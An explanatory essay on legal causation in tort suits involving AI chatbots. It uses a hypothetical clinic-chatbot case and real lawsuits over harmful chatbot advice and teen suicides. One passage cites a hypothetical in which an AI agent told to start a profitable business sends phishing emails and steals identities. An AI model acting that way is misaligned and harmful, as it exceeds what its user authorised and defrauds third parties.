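# Legal causation when an AI system is only one cause of an injury

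## What an injured person must prove, and whom they can sue

Legal causation is the connection that a court requires between a defendant's wrongful conduct and another person's injury before it makes the defendant pay. It belongs to tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for harm done to them outside any contract. Courts developed most of the rules in cases about road accidents, medicines and faulty machines. The rules are harder to apply when an AI system is only one of several causes. For example, a chatbot gives bad advice, a person acts on it, and a professional misses the mistake. Each of these may be a cause of the resulting injury in the everyday sense, but a court must decide whether the company behind the AI system is legally responsible for it.

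American courts have started on the first major batch of tort suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots (Ramakrishnan 2026, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). Some concern medical advice. One user alleges that ChatGPT's answers led him to put off care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another suit, parents allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule for tapering their daughter's anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. All of these accusations come from complaints, which are filed at the start of a case,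 before anything has been proven.

### Negligence and strict product liability

The injured person who sues, called the plaintiff, will usually bring one or both of two claims. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It has five elements, and the plaintiff needs every one of them:

- **Duty:** the law requires this kind of defendant to take reasonable care in this kind of situation.
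- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
- **Factual cause:** the breach contributed to the injury as a matter of fact.
- **Proximate cause**, also called scope of liability: the injury is not too remote from the risk that made the conduct wrongful.
- **Injury:** the plaintiff suffered harm of a kind that tort law compensates.

Courts count the elements of negligence differently. In *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, Hecht (2009), writing for the Iowa Supreme Court, listed four elements and then divided causation into two parts. California's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), lists only three: negligence, harm, and proof that the negligence "was a substantial factor in causing" the harm. It omits duty because jurors do not decide it. The difference is mostly organizational. The distinction between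 the two kinds of cause matters more. CALI's casebook chapter *Negligence* describes factual cause as a descriptive question and proximate cause as a normative one. Someone can therefore cause an injury in fact and still owe nothing for it, because legal liability does not extend that far.

Strict product liability makes sellers of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes, without separate proof that they were careless. The defect may be in how the product was made, in its design, or in a missing warning. For a manufacturing defect, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025) requires proof that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that the product had the defect when it left the defendant's possession, and that the defect was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. The Council's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* gives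 one test for a design defect, which is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected. Under this test, the failure to perform that safely must have been a substantial factor in the harm.

So a seller that took every possible care can still lose a strict liability case, but it should not lose one without causation. In both negligence and strict liability claims, the plaintiff must connect the injury to the negligence, the defect or the unsafe performance, not just show that a chatbot was involved.

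Courts still disagree about whether software counts as a product. Abungu (2026) points out in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that negligence does not depend on the answer. This is one reason negligence remains the more widely available claim.

### The possible defendants

An injured person cannot usefully sue the AI system itself. Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI systems are neither humans nor corporations and "have no pockets from which to pay". In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity. The defendants are people and companies, and it helps to distinguish four roles.

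The developer is the company that builds and trains an AI model. The deployer is the organization that uses an AI system with customers, patients or the public. The user is the person who types the question or operates the tool, and a bystander is someone who is hurt without having used the system. A patient who asks a chatbot about her symptoms is a user, but if her doctor asks it instead and she is hurt as a result, she is a bystander.

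OpenAI both builds its models and runs ChatGPT, so the pastor and the parents had one obvious company to sue. When a hospital or a bank builds its own service on another company's model, the plaintiff can sue both, along with any human professional who made a mistake, and each defendant has a reason to blame the others. Lior would assign responsibility to whoever controls the system, which is usually the designer or manufacturer early in the system's life and increasingly the operator or owner who can monitor it as use spreads.

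Duty is harder for a bystander to prove when a human attacker inflicted the injury. In California, a defendant has no general duty to protect people from a third party's conduct unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the third party, such as a university's relationship with its students during coursework. OpenAI has made a similar argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says in its motion to dismiss that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn.

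### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

In an American jury trial the judge states the law and the jury finds the facts. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5000. Duties of the Judge and Jury* (2026) tells jurors to follow the law exactly as the judge gives it, even if they disagree with it. Whether a duty exists is a question of law, so it goes to the judge. Breach and both kinds of causation normally go to the jury. The judge takes them away only when reasonable people could not differ about the answer, which in Hecht's account of Iowa law happens in "very exceptional cases". (In England a judge sitting alone decides almost every injury claim, so this division matters much less there.)

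Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. In California, the judge considers foreseeability in general terms when deciding duty, asking whether the category of careless conduct is likely enough to lead to the kind of harm at issue. The jury then considers foreseeability on the particular facts, once for breach and once for proximate cause.

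Some states do it differently. In *Thompson*, the Iowa court removed foreseeability from the duty decision, following the Restatement (Third) of Torts. The Restatement is a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers, and courts may adopt or ignore it. Tennessee declined to do the same as Iowa, according to *The "New" Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010), and Delaware's highest court rejected the Restatement's whole approach to duty. An AI company whose main defence is that nobody could have foreseen the injury can ask a Tennessee judge to find no duty for that reason, but in Iowa it will generally have to persuade a jury.

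### "More likely than not"

The plaintiff must prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence. The federal wording, in the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, is that the claim must be "more probably true than not true". English and Canadian lawyers call the same standard the balance of probabilities. It is far below the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and people often describe it as anything over 50%. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the defendant wins. Under the Judicial Council of California's *California Civil Jury Instruction CACI 200 Obligation to Prove More Likely True* (2023), jurors who cannot decide whether something is more likely true than not must treat it as unproved.

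The standard works as a threshold. If a jury puts the chance of causation at 60%, it treats causation as proved rather than awarding 60% of the loss. At 40%, it treats causation as not proved.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), then still a draft, applies this standard to factual cause and puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff. In medical cases the proof usually comes from expert witnesses, who must also meet the standard. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025), a chapter of the manual that American federal judges use for scientific evidence, cites a ruling that it is not enough for an expert to say the negligence "might or may have caused" an injury. Lawyers often ask doctors for an opinion to a "reasonable medical certainty", which most courts take to mean more likely than not, though it sounds much stricter.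 Doctors have no standard of proof to satisfy in their ordinary work, and they treat patients while holding several hypotheses open.

The defendant has to prove some things too. A defendant who says that the plaintiff was also careless must prove that the plaintiff was careless and that this helped cause the injury, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026). A manufacturer that blames misuse of its product can escape strict liability completely only if it proves that the misuse was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*.

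### The same question at three stages

A plaintiff must plead each element of the claim, produce evidence about it, and then persuade the judge or jury. The course notes *Torts notes* treat these as separate burdens, and a case can end at any of the three stages.

On a **motion to dismiss**, which California's state courts call a demurrer, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, without weighing evidence, and decides whether they would support a valid claim. Federal courts also require that the claim be plausible. The plaintiff therefore needs only to allege a causal connection that the law could recognise. Duty is the defendant's best target at this stage because it is a question of law. Reynolds and Scales, who write for defence lawyers, call the no-duty argument "a potent weapon".

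The best-known AI ruling so far comes from this stage. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after her teenage son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward. News that a suit against an AI company has "survived" generally means only that a judge has let it continue. Character.AI later settled (Stan 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

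**Summary judgment** comes after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. At this stage the plaintiff needs evidence. The judge reads it in the light most favourable to whichever side is resisting the motion, and ends the case only if there is "no genuine issue as to any material fact". In *Thompson*, for example, a couple took a trampoline apart and left the pieces in their yard, about 38 feet from a gravel road. A few weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and crashed. The trial judge granted summary judgment to the couple, reasoning that nobody could have foreseen that the trampoline would end up on the road. The Iowa Supreme Court reversed, which entitled the driver to a trial but not yet to compensation.

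At trial, the plaintiff must persuade the jury that their account of causation is more likely true than not, but the judge can decide the case before it reaches the jury. Doyle (2011) describes an Iowa case in which a 13-year-old girl got off at the wrong school bus stop and was later murdered. Her parents sued the bus company. After they presented their evidence, the judge directed a verdict for the company, ruling that the murder lay outside the scope of the risk, and the parents appealed. An appeals court can also overturn a jury's verdict. Reynolds and Scales describe a warehouse fire that destroyed a manufacturer's stock, after which a jury awarded $39.5 million over an allegedly careless inspection of the building. The Iowa Supreme Court threw out the award because there was no evidence that the inspection firm had caused the loss.

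### The causal questions, in order

Causation breaks up into smaller questions, which are easiest to take in this order:

1. Would the injury have happened anyway, without the defendant's wrongful conduct? This is the but-for test. With it goes tortious-aspect causation, the requirement that the wrongful feature of the conduct, and not merely the conduct as a whole, caused the injury. Where the complaint is about a missing warning, some courts apply a heeding presumption: they assume, unless the defendant rebuts it, that the person would have followed an adequate one.
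2. What if several causes were at work, or the only proof is statistical? California and some other states use the substantial factor test, which is whether the conduct contributed to the harm in more than a trivial way.
3. Was the harm foreseeable, and does it fall within proximate cause?
4. Did somebody else's conduct intervene? An intervening act is something the victim or another person does after the defendant's conduct and before the injury. If it relieves the defendant of liability, it is a superseding cause. The last act may be the user's own, a third person's crime, or a mistake by a doctor, driver or other operator.
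5. Does it matter that the victim was unusually fragile? The eggshell-plaintiff rule makes the wrongdoer pay for the full injury all the same.
6. Who pays how much? Comparative fault divides responsibility by percentages, including a share for the victim. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any one liable defendant.

There is also a policy dispute running underneath all six, about which causation standard the law ought to apply to deployers.

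### Ana's case

In a hypothetical case, a chain of clinics (the deployer) offers its patients an advice chatbot built on a model from another company (the developer). The system came with a step that alerts clinic staff to urgent messages, and staff who receive an alert tell the patient to go to hospital. The chain was careless in switching that step off.

Ana is 58 and takes a blood thinner, a medicine that reduces clotting and so makes bleeding more dangerous. After a fall, she writes to the chatbot that she has a headache, and it tells her to rest. No alert reaches the staff. That evening she speaks to a telephone nurse, who is independent of the clinic chain and also fails to send her to hospital.

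Ana has a brain bleed, is treated late, and is left with a lasting disability. Her losses total $2,000,000, of which $1,200,000 is economic (such as care costs and lost earnings) and $800,000 is non-economic (such as pain and lost enjoyment of life). Among patients with similar bleeds, 30% of those treated promptly are left with a lasting disability, compared with 75% of those treated late.

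## Would the injury have happened anyway? The but-for test

The clinic chain was careless and Ana is disabled, but her claim also requires that the carelessness caused the disability. Courts first apply the but-for test by asking whether Ana would have the disability today even if the chain had taken reasonable care. If she would, the carelessness was not a factual cause and the chain owes her nothing, however bad its conduct was.

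The carelessness does not have to be the only cause. Ana's fall was also a but-for cause of her disability, and the nurse's mistake may have been another. Wagner (2024) writes in *Causal AI* that factual causation in law generally means the but-for test, which has survived decades of criticism.

The but-for test depends on what would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which nobody can observe. Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. Stopping would almost certainly have prevented the collision, but that is still an inference from the circumstances. So every plaintiff, including one in an AI case, asks the court to infer causation from indirect evidence, and cases differ only in how strong that inference is.

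### Building the comparison

Robertson (2009) breaks the test into four steps:

1. Identify the injury.
2. Identify the negligent conduct.
3. Imagine that conduct corrected just enough to stop being negligent, and change nothing else.
4. Ask whether the plaintiff would probably have escaped the injury.

In Ana's case the injury is the lasting disability, not the bleed. The negligent conduct is switching off the alert step, so in the corrected version the step is on. The model that answers her, her headache and her blood thinner stay the same.

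The two sides are likely to disagree most about the correction, because they will want to change different things. A world with no chatbot is the wrong comparison here, because nobody alleges that it was careless to offer patients one. That comparison could help either side, since without the chatbot Ana might have phoned the clinic and spoken to someone who sent her to hospital, or she might have gone to bed.

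It would be the right one if the alleged negligence were releasing the system in the first place. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can consider such a claim, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling, *Lance v. Wyeth*, that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly markets a drug too harmful for anyone to use. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to take a narrower approach. He points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts look at whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He thinks they will similarly look at whether an AI company followed established safety practices.

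Ana's case should be compared with one in which the same chatbot has the missing safeguard restored. She would write the same message, the alert would reach the staff, and they would tell her to go to hospital. This does not settle whether she would have gone or whether going would have helped.

The chain may instead argue that she would have found the same bad advice elsewhere, since plenty of web pages recommend rest for a headache. That matters only if this advice would have changed the outcome in the corrected world, and for Ana it probably would not have, because the clinic would still have called her. The argument is much stronger when the complaint is that a chatbot should have refused to answer. If an attacker could have found the same instructions with a two-minute search, a refusal might not have prevented the injury.

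Wright (2022), in *Causation (Contribution) and the 'No Worse Off' Limitation on Liability*, defends a general limit under which a defendant does not pay for harm the plaintiff would have suffered anyway. But in a mailing-list discussion, Wright restricted this limit to cases where nobody would have been legally responsible for the alternative cause. On his view, a company could not escape liability by showing that a chatbot from a second, equally careless company would have done the same damage. The plain but-for test would let the company escape, which is one reason courts sometimes depart from the test when there are several wrongdoers.

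There is also a problem when the defendant could have met its duty in more than one way. The clinic chain might argue that it didn't need the alert step, because a notice telling patients not to use the chatbot in emergencies would have been enough. The court would then compare what happened with what would have happened if the chain had given that notice, which Ana might have ignored. Robertson's third step seems to favour the chain, because that step corrects the defendant's conduct only as far as necessary.

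In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (Supreme Court of California, 1970), a father and his five-year-old son had drowned in a motel pool. State law required a lifeguard or a sign warning that there was none, and the motel had neither. The motel argued that a sign would have made no difference, since the two were alone at the pool and could see that there was no lifeguard. The court refused to use a sign as the comparison. It held that the law mainly required a lifeguard, and that owners who provided neither a lifeguard nor a sign must answer for the lack of a lifeguard. It also noted that an owner can easily assert that a swimmer would have ignored a sign, which a bereaved family would find hard to disprove. The ruling depends on the wording and purpose of a statute, so Ana could use it only as an analogy unless a statute or regulation required the alert step.

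### The wrongful feature has to matter

Correcting only the negligent part of the conduct incorporates the requirement of tortious-aspect causation, which is that the wrongful feature itself must have caused the injury. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, treat this as a fundamental requirement of legal responsibility in both tort and criminal law. For example, if a driver going ten miles per hour over the limit collides with another car, the driving helped cause the collision, but the extra ten miles per hour may not have. Abraham notes that the speeding alone is ordinarily not enough evidence that the extra speed was a cause.

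The requirement matters a great deal for AI, because a chatbot can give bad advice even when everyone behind it has been careful. To win a negligence claim, Ana has to connect her disability to the switched-off alert, and proving that the advice to rest kept her at home is not enough.

Weil has argued that this will make it hard to hold AI developers liable for negligence. In Ramakrishnan's account of the argument, a developer carelessly releases a model without enough safety testing, and the model gives someone advice that injures them. The plaintiff must prove that more testing would have prevented the injury. They must show that the tests would have exposed this failure, that the developer would then have held the model back or added a safeguard, and that the safeguard would have worked in this conversation. The models are too opaque for anyone to trace the connection through their inner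 workings.

Weil's article gives a more extreme example, in which a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business and the agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. The victims would have to prove that the developer had failed to take "some specific precautionary measure that would have prevented the injury". Weil says they may not be able to, so he proposes strict liability.

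I think it helps to separate a missing part from a missing process, because Weil's argument is much stronger for the process.

Ana can point to a particular switch, and an expert can turn it back on and see what happens. Nobody can do that with a test that was never run, so the plaintiff would have to reconstruct which test a careful developer would have chosen, who would have read the results and what they would have decided. Company records might help a little. If they show that the developer delayed two earlier models over similar results, it would probably have delayed this one too.

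### How courts relax the proof

Ramakrishnan accepts that the worry has some merit. He replies that courts have faced the same difficulty many times, and that they often require less proof when the ordinary rules would shut out a whole category of plausible claims.

His first example is the heeding presumption. A person who never received a warning can rarely prove what she would have done if she had. Courts that apply the presumption, as in *Payne v. Soft Sheen Products* (District of Columbia, 1985), let her reach the jury on fairly weak evidence. The defendant can rebut it, for example by showing that she had ignored similar warnings before.

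A broader rule comes from *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under Connecticut law. The government admitted that its staff had negligently prescribed Mrs. Zuchowicz 1,600 milligrams of the drug Danocrine, double the authorised maximum. She took that dose for a month, developed a rare and fatal lung disease, and died. So few people had ever taken that much that there were no studies to rely on.

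Judge Guido Calabresi considered separately whether Danocrine had caused the disease and whether the overdose had. The trial judge could find that the drug had caused it, because the experts had excluded the other known drug-related causes and the symptoms had started soon after she began taking Danocrine. But prescribing Danocrine was not negligent in itself, so the plaintiff also had to show that the overdose was responsible. For this Calabresi relied on what he called a strong causal link. If an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular type of accident, and that type of accident happens, this is enough to support a finding that the negligence caused it. The negligent party then has to produce evidence against the finding. In an older case about a night-time collision with an unlit vehicle, such evidence might have been a full moon or very bright street lights.

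Courts were not always so generous to plaintiffs. In 1929 a New York court denied recovery for the death of a man found unconscious at the foot of an illegally unlit stairway, because there was no proof that the darkness had made him fall. In a similar case, a Louisiana court had earlier ruled for a railway passenger who fell on unlit station stairs, reasoning that the negligence "greatly multiplies the chances of accident".

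*Zuchowicz* could help Ana, because the alert step is there to catch urgent messages that the chatbot handles badly, which is what went wrong. But Abraham doubts that the causal finding in *Zuchowicz* had a real basis, since nobody had linked the drug to the disease before, and his impression is that many other torts scholars doubt it too. The court did have some direct evidence, since one expert testified that the timing pointed to the overdose and not merely to the drug. Abraham would consider whether conventional proof was impossible, whether there was another serious possible cause, and whether the defendant had refuted the plaintiff's choice of comparison group. Many chatbot plaintiffs will have trouble ruling out other causes, because people often consult a chatbot when they are already ill or in distress.

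*Haft* went further than *Zuchowicz* by shifting the burden of proof to the motel. Nobody saw the father and son drown. The Supreme Court of California reasoned that a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the motel's negligence had also removed the evidence of what happened. The family had shown that a competent lifeguard would very likely have saved the two, and could not prove more. The court therefore ordered a new trial, at which the motel would have to prove that the lack of a lifeguard was not a cause.

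A plaintiff could similarly argue that the careless failure to test a model is also why nobody knows what the tests would have found. This argument is reasonable, but it extends *Haft*. The family in that case still had to produce facts strongly suggesting that a rescue would have happened, and a plaintiff who knows nothing about what testing would have revealed may be unable to produce comparable evidence.

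According to the commentary to section 28 of the Restatement (Third), which Ramakrishnan quotes, when there is little doubt about the wrongdoing, judges often demand less proof that it caused the injury. They are readiest to do so for a plaintiff who has gathered all the evidence she reasonably could. Ramakrishnan gives the example of *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers*, a 1962 case in which a sailor was missing from a ship and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The captain chose not to attempt a rescue. It was far from clear that a search would have found the sailor alive, but the appeals court made the shipowner pay full damages.

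Ramakrishnan adds a practical reason for this leniency. Juries usually return a general verdict, a single answer on liability that covers both breach and causation, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weaker evidence of causation.

Ramakrishnan's reply shows that plaintiffs can overcome Weil's problem in negligence claims, but not that they usually will. Leniency depends on the judge and on how clear the breach is, and Ramakrishnan himself says that without such doctrines a judge will have little to go on in many AI cases. One of his examples is a child with an existing mental illness who dies by suicide after using a chatbot. OpenAI describes the teenager in *Raine v. OpenAI* the same way and denies causation.

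### The probability that the wrong made the difference

Where there are statistics, an expert can put a number on the but-for question. Call the risk of injury with the wrong p1, and the risk without it p0. Among people who were exposed to the wrong and suffered the injury, the share who would otherwise have escaped it is

(p1 − p0) / p1

Of 100 patients with bleeds like Ana's, 75 would end up disabled if doctors treated them all late, and 30 if doctors treated them all promptly. So the delay causes 45 of the 75 disabilities, or 60%.

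It is easy to stop at the subtraction and report 45%. That is the chance that delay will make the difference for a patient whose outcome nobody knows yet. But Ana is already disabled, so she belongs to the 75 and not just to the 100. Wagner calls these forward-looking and backward-looking causation, and courts want the backward-looking kind. Here the choice of denominator moves the answer from one side of 50% to the other. (The formula gives more than 50% only when the wrong more than doubles the risk.)

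The formula is only as good as its assumptions:

- **The two groups are otherwise alike.** Perhaps patients who live alone get to hospital later and also recover less well. Then some of the gap between 75% and 30% comes from living alone, and 60% is too high. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. Wagner's example is that ice cream sales and crime rise together because warm weather increases both. A randomised trial would remove the problem, but nobody can ethically delay treatment for brain bleeds at random.
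- **The plaintiff is like the groups.** Ana is 58 and takes a blood thinner. If the published figures come mostly from patients who don't, they may be wrong for her in either direction. Abraham calls this the reference-class problem, and notes that the law often has only intuition for choosing the class.
- **The wrong never protects anyone.** Suppose that prompt surgery disables 5 of the 100 patients, who would have been fine with late treatment. Then only 25 patients would be disabled either way, the delay accounts for 50 of the 75, and the true figure is 67%. If this assumption fails, the formula gives too low a number.
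- **The injury is all or nothing.** A patient whose disability would have been milder with prompt care counts as someone who would have been disabled anyway.

### Ana's numbers

Ana's expert reruns the logged conversation 1,000 times on the system as the chain deployed it. In 700 runs, the chatbot gives the harmful advice to rest and nobody corrects it. With the alert step switched on, that happens in 50 of 1,000 runs. The formula gives (700 − 50)/700, or about 93%, as the chance that the safeguard would have made a difference at this stage.

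Suppose the evidence also shows an 80% chance that Ana would have gone to hospital if the staff had told her to. Based on the medical figures, prompt care would then have had a 60% chance of preventing the disability. The chain's lawyers multiply all three probabilities.

| Link | Ordinary proof | With the heeding presumption |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard would have replaced the harmful advice | 93% | 93% |
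| Ana would have gone to hospital | 80% | treated as certain |
| Prompt care would have prevented the disability | 60% | 60% |
| All three together | about 45% | about 56% |

Ana loses at 45% but can recover for the whole injury at 56%, so her $2,000,000 claim depends on the presumption. She might not get the presumption, because it developed for missing product warnings and some courts don't apply it at all. She would have to argue that a call from the clinic telling her to go to hospital amounts to a warning.

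### Whether to multiply

A jury may never do this calculation. California's jury instructions present causation as a single question, with no direction to assign each link a probability and multiply them. Jurors who considered the links one at a time would find each more likely than not (93%, 80% and 60%), so Ana would win without any presumption.

The case for multiplying the probabilities is that Ana has to prove the whole chain, which is less certain than any one of its uncertain links. If five links are each 80% likely, the whole chain is only 33% likely. If courts approved each link separately, they would hold defendants liable for many injuries that the defendants probably did not cause.

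But multiplication is right only if the links are independent, and these may not be. Patients with the worst headaches may be the most willing to go to hospital, and may also have the largest bleeds, which prompt care is less likely to cure. In that case the 60% is too high for the patients who would have gone. The correlation could also be the reverse, which would help Ana's case.

The figures are also averages, and the jury will hear evidence about Ana herself. Her sister might testify that Ana has never ignored a doctor's instruction and that she would have driven Ana to hospital that night. If the jury believes her and raises the 80% to 95%, the product becomes 53% and Ana wins under the ordinary standard of proof.

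It is also not obvious why courts should insist on multiplying probabilities within a single element when they don't require it between elements. A jury that is 70% sure of breach and 70% sure of causation finds for the plaintiff, although the chance of both may be only 49%. Still, the multiplication is correct if the probabilities are, and a defendant has strong reason to show it to the jury.

### Replaying the conversation

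The 93% is unusual evidence. An expert can test a chatbot many times with and without a safeguard, and doesn't need to understand the model's inner workings to do so. This comes close to repeating a car crash a thousand times with and without working brakes, which nobody can do. Such tests somewhat weaken the argument from opacity, at least where the complaint is about a safeguard that someone can switch on.

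Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) were less hopeful. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, they studied hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and educational robots for the European Commission's research centre. They assumed that the defendant cooperated and handed over its documentation, training data and logs, but still concluded that an expert could have considerable difficulty proving causation because of features such as opacity, unpredictability and continuous learning. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) similarly describe the behaviour of AI systems as stochastic, dynamic and adaptive, and each of these traits can make a replay unreliable.

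The expert first needs the log, which should include everything the model received: Ana's messages, the deployer's hidden instructions, any documents the system looked up, and anything it remembered from earlier conversations. A transcript of the visible messages can look complete while omitting the other inputs. No log shows what Ana did after she closed the window, and sometimes no log exists. Ramakrishnan notes that a company that runs its model on its own servers can record how people use it, but a company that publishes the model for anyone to download usually cannot. Victims of a cyberattack may then be unable to show that the attacker used that model, so the causation requirement gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release.

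The expert also needs the same version of the model. Companies often update and retire models, so a rerun on the current version may test a different product. If the new version tells Ana to go straight to hospital, that does not show that the old one would have done so. The settings need to match too. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into each reply, and at a low temperature the 700 harmful runs might become 1,000 or none. Whoever runs the replay can choose settings that suit their side, so the expert should use the recorded settings and say which ones they had to guess.

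A company that reruns the conversation once and gets good advice has shown very little, because even the system as deployed gives a harmless result 30% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the margin of error on the 700 harmful results is only about three percentage points. But more runs can't correct for an unfaithful setup, such as one that tests the wrong version.

Long conversations are harder to replay. The expert can rerun Ana's first message exactly. But suppose that in one run the chatbot asks whether she takes any medicines, which it did not ask on the day. The log contains no answer, so the expert can either paste in her original second message, which may no longer make sense, or invent a reply. The rest of the replay then depends partly on a guess about what Ana would have said. In suits about months of conversation, this problem could affect nearly everything after the first few messages.

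Finally, the defendant may have lost or deleted the evidence. In the California case *Galanek v. Wismar* (1999), a client sued her lawyer for malpractice because he had allowed the defective car at the centre of her claim to be destroyed. He argued that she could not prove she would have won, but the court would not let him benefit from a gap in the proof that his own negligence had created. Plaintiff Magazine's *My dog ate your evidence*, written for lawyers who represent injured people, argues that the same reasoning could shift the burden of proof to a shop that erases its surveillance video. If the clinic chain deleted Ana's log, or let the developer retire the model version after learning of her injury, she could argue that the chain should have to prove what the replay would have shown.

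## When several causes were at work or the proof is statistical

An injury can have any number of but-for causes. If the clinic chain had left the alert on, its staff would have told Ana to go to hospital, and so would a careful telephone nurse. Assuming Ana would have listened to either, both failures were necessary for the delay. The chain may argue that the nurse's mistake was enough to keep Ana at home. But with the alert on, she would already have been in hospital that evening and would have had no reason to speak to the nurse.

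Four other situations are harder, and people often confuse them:

- Each of two causes would have been enough alone.
- Many causes each added something, and the defendant says its own part was small.
- One of several careless defendants did the harm, but nobody knows which.
- The defendant probably did not cause the injury, but reduced the victim's chance of escaping it.

Courts have a different rule for each, and using the wrong one can change who wins.

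### Two causes, each enough alone

The standard example is two fires that merge, as in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (Wisconsin, 1927). A locomotive started one fire, which joined another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed the property, so neither was a but-for cause. Under the but-for test, two careless people who set such fires would both escape liability, although either would have been liable if he had acted alone. The court nevertheless held the railway liable.

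Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) generalises the result. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the same harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause. Opinions differ when the other cause is nobody's fault. The *Kingston* court said that the railway would have owed nothing if the second fire had been natural, and Wright's "no worse off" limit gives the same result. Under section 27, the railway's fire would still be a factual cause.

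The NESS test explains why both fires are causes. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré had the basic idea, and Wright developed and named it. A condition is a cause if it was a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**ufficient **s**et, meaning a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the result. The set can leave out other things that happened.

Suppose Ben asks two chatbots, from unrelated companies A and B, whether he can take a new painkiller with his heart medicine. Both companies have been careless, and both chatbots say yes. Ben would have relied on either answer alone. He takes the painkiller and the combination injures him. To test A's answer:

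1. Form a set from A's answer, Ben's willingness to act on one answer, the way the two drugs interact, and the fact that nobody corrected him. Leave out B's answer.
2. Check that the set is enough to produce the injury. It is.
3. Remove A's answer. What remains in the set would not have injured him, so A's answer was necessary to the set and is a cause.

The same steps make B's answer a cause. Small changes in the facts matter a great deal, though:

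| Facts | But-for causes | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|
| Ben reads both answers and would have acted on either | Neither | A and B |
| Ben would act only if both chatbots agreed | A and B | A and B |
| Three chatbots say yes, and Ben wanted any two to agree | None | All three |
| Ben acts on A's answer at once, but would have asked B if A had refused | Neither | A only |

Section 27 does not literally cover the three-chatbot case, because no single answer was enough to cause the injury. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2017), a cigarette case, a California appeal court accepted that the but-for test also fails when "partial combinations" of several causes would have been enough.

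Timestamped chat logs would help a court choose the right row of this table, but they can't show how many answers Ben needed. The evidence for that would come mostly from his own testimony. NESS has this weakness in AI cases generally. Known physical laws govern how fire burns timber, but no such law determines whether one reassuring answer is enough to make a person swallow a tablet.

NESS is also hard to apply to pairs of omissions. A developer might never warn its customers about a fault, and a deployer might never read the developer's notices. Correcting only one omission would not have prevented the injury, because the deployer would either have missed the warning or found none to read. Theorists still disagree about which omission caused the injury, or whether both did.

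### Many causes that each added something

California uses the substantial factor test for factual causation. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a 12-year-old boy drowned in a lake on an outing with a friend's family. The jury found that the friend's parents were careless but that their carelessness was not a cause of the death. The trial judge had given a but-for instruction that used the phrase "proximate cause", and the Supreme Court of California thought jurors might take this to mean the nearest cause in time or space. It told trial judges to ask jurors instead whether the conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The ruling matters for chatbot cases because the nearest cause is usually something the user did. Ayanian cites *Mitchell* in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* and predicts that the negligence claims against OpenAI over users'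 violence and suicides will probably depend on causation.

Under the Judicial Council of California's current instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), jurors decide whether a reasonable person would see the conduct as contributing to the harm, and a "remote or trivial" contribution is not enough. The Council's companion instruction, *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), adds that a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor.

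This test is usually not much easier to satisfy than the but-for test. The first instruction has an optional last sentence, which says that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. According to the Judicial Council of California, leaving that sentence out can be a legal error. Judges leave it out when each of several causes was enough alone to produce the harm, and in those cases the substantial-factor test can be met where but-for cannot. The substantial-factor test also excludes negligible contributions and gives jurors plainer words. It does not lower the standard of proof, so when the chain of probabilities in Ana's case came to 45%, she would have lost in California too.

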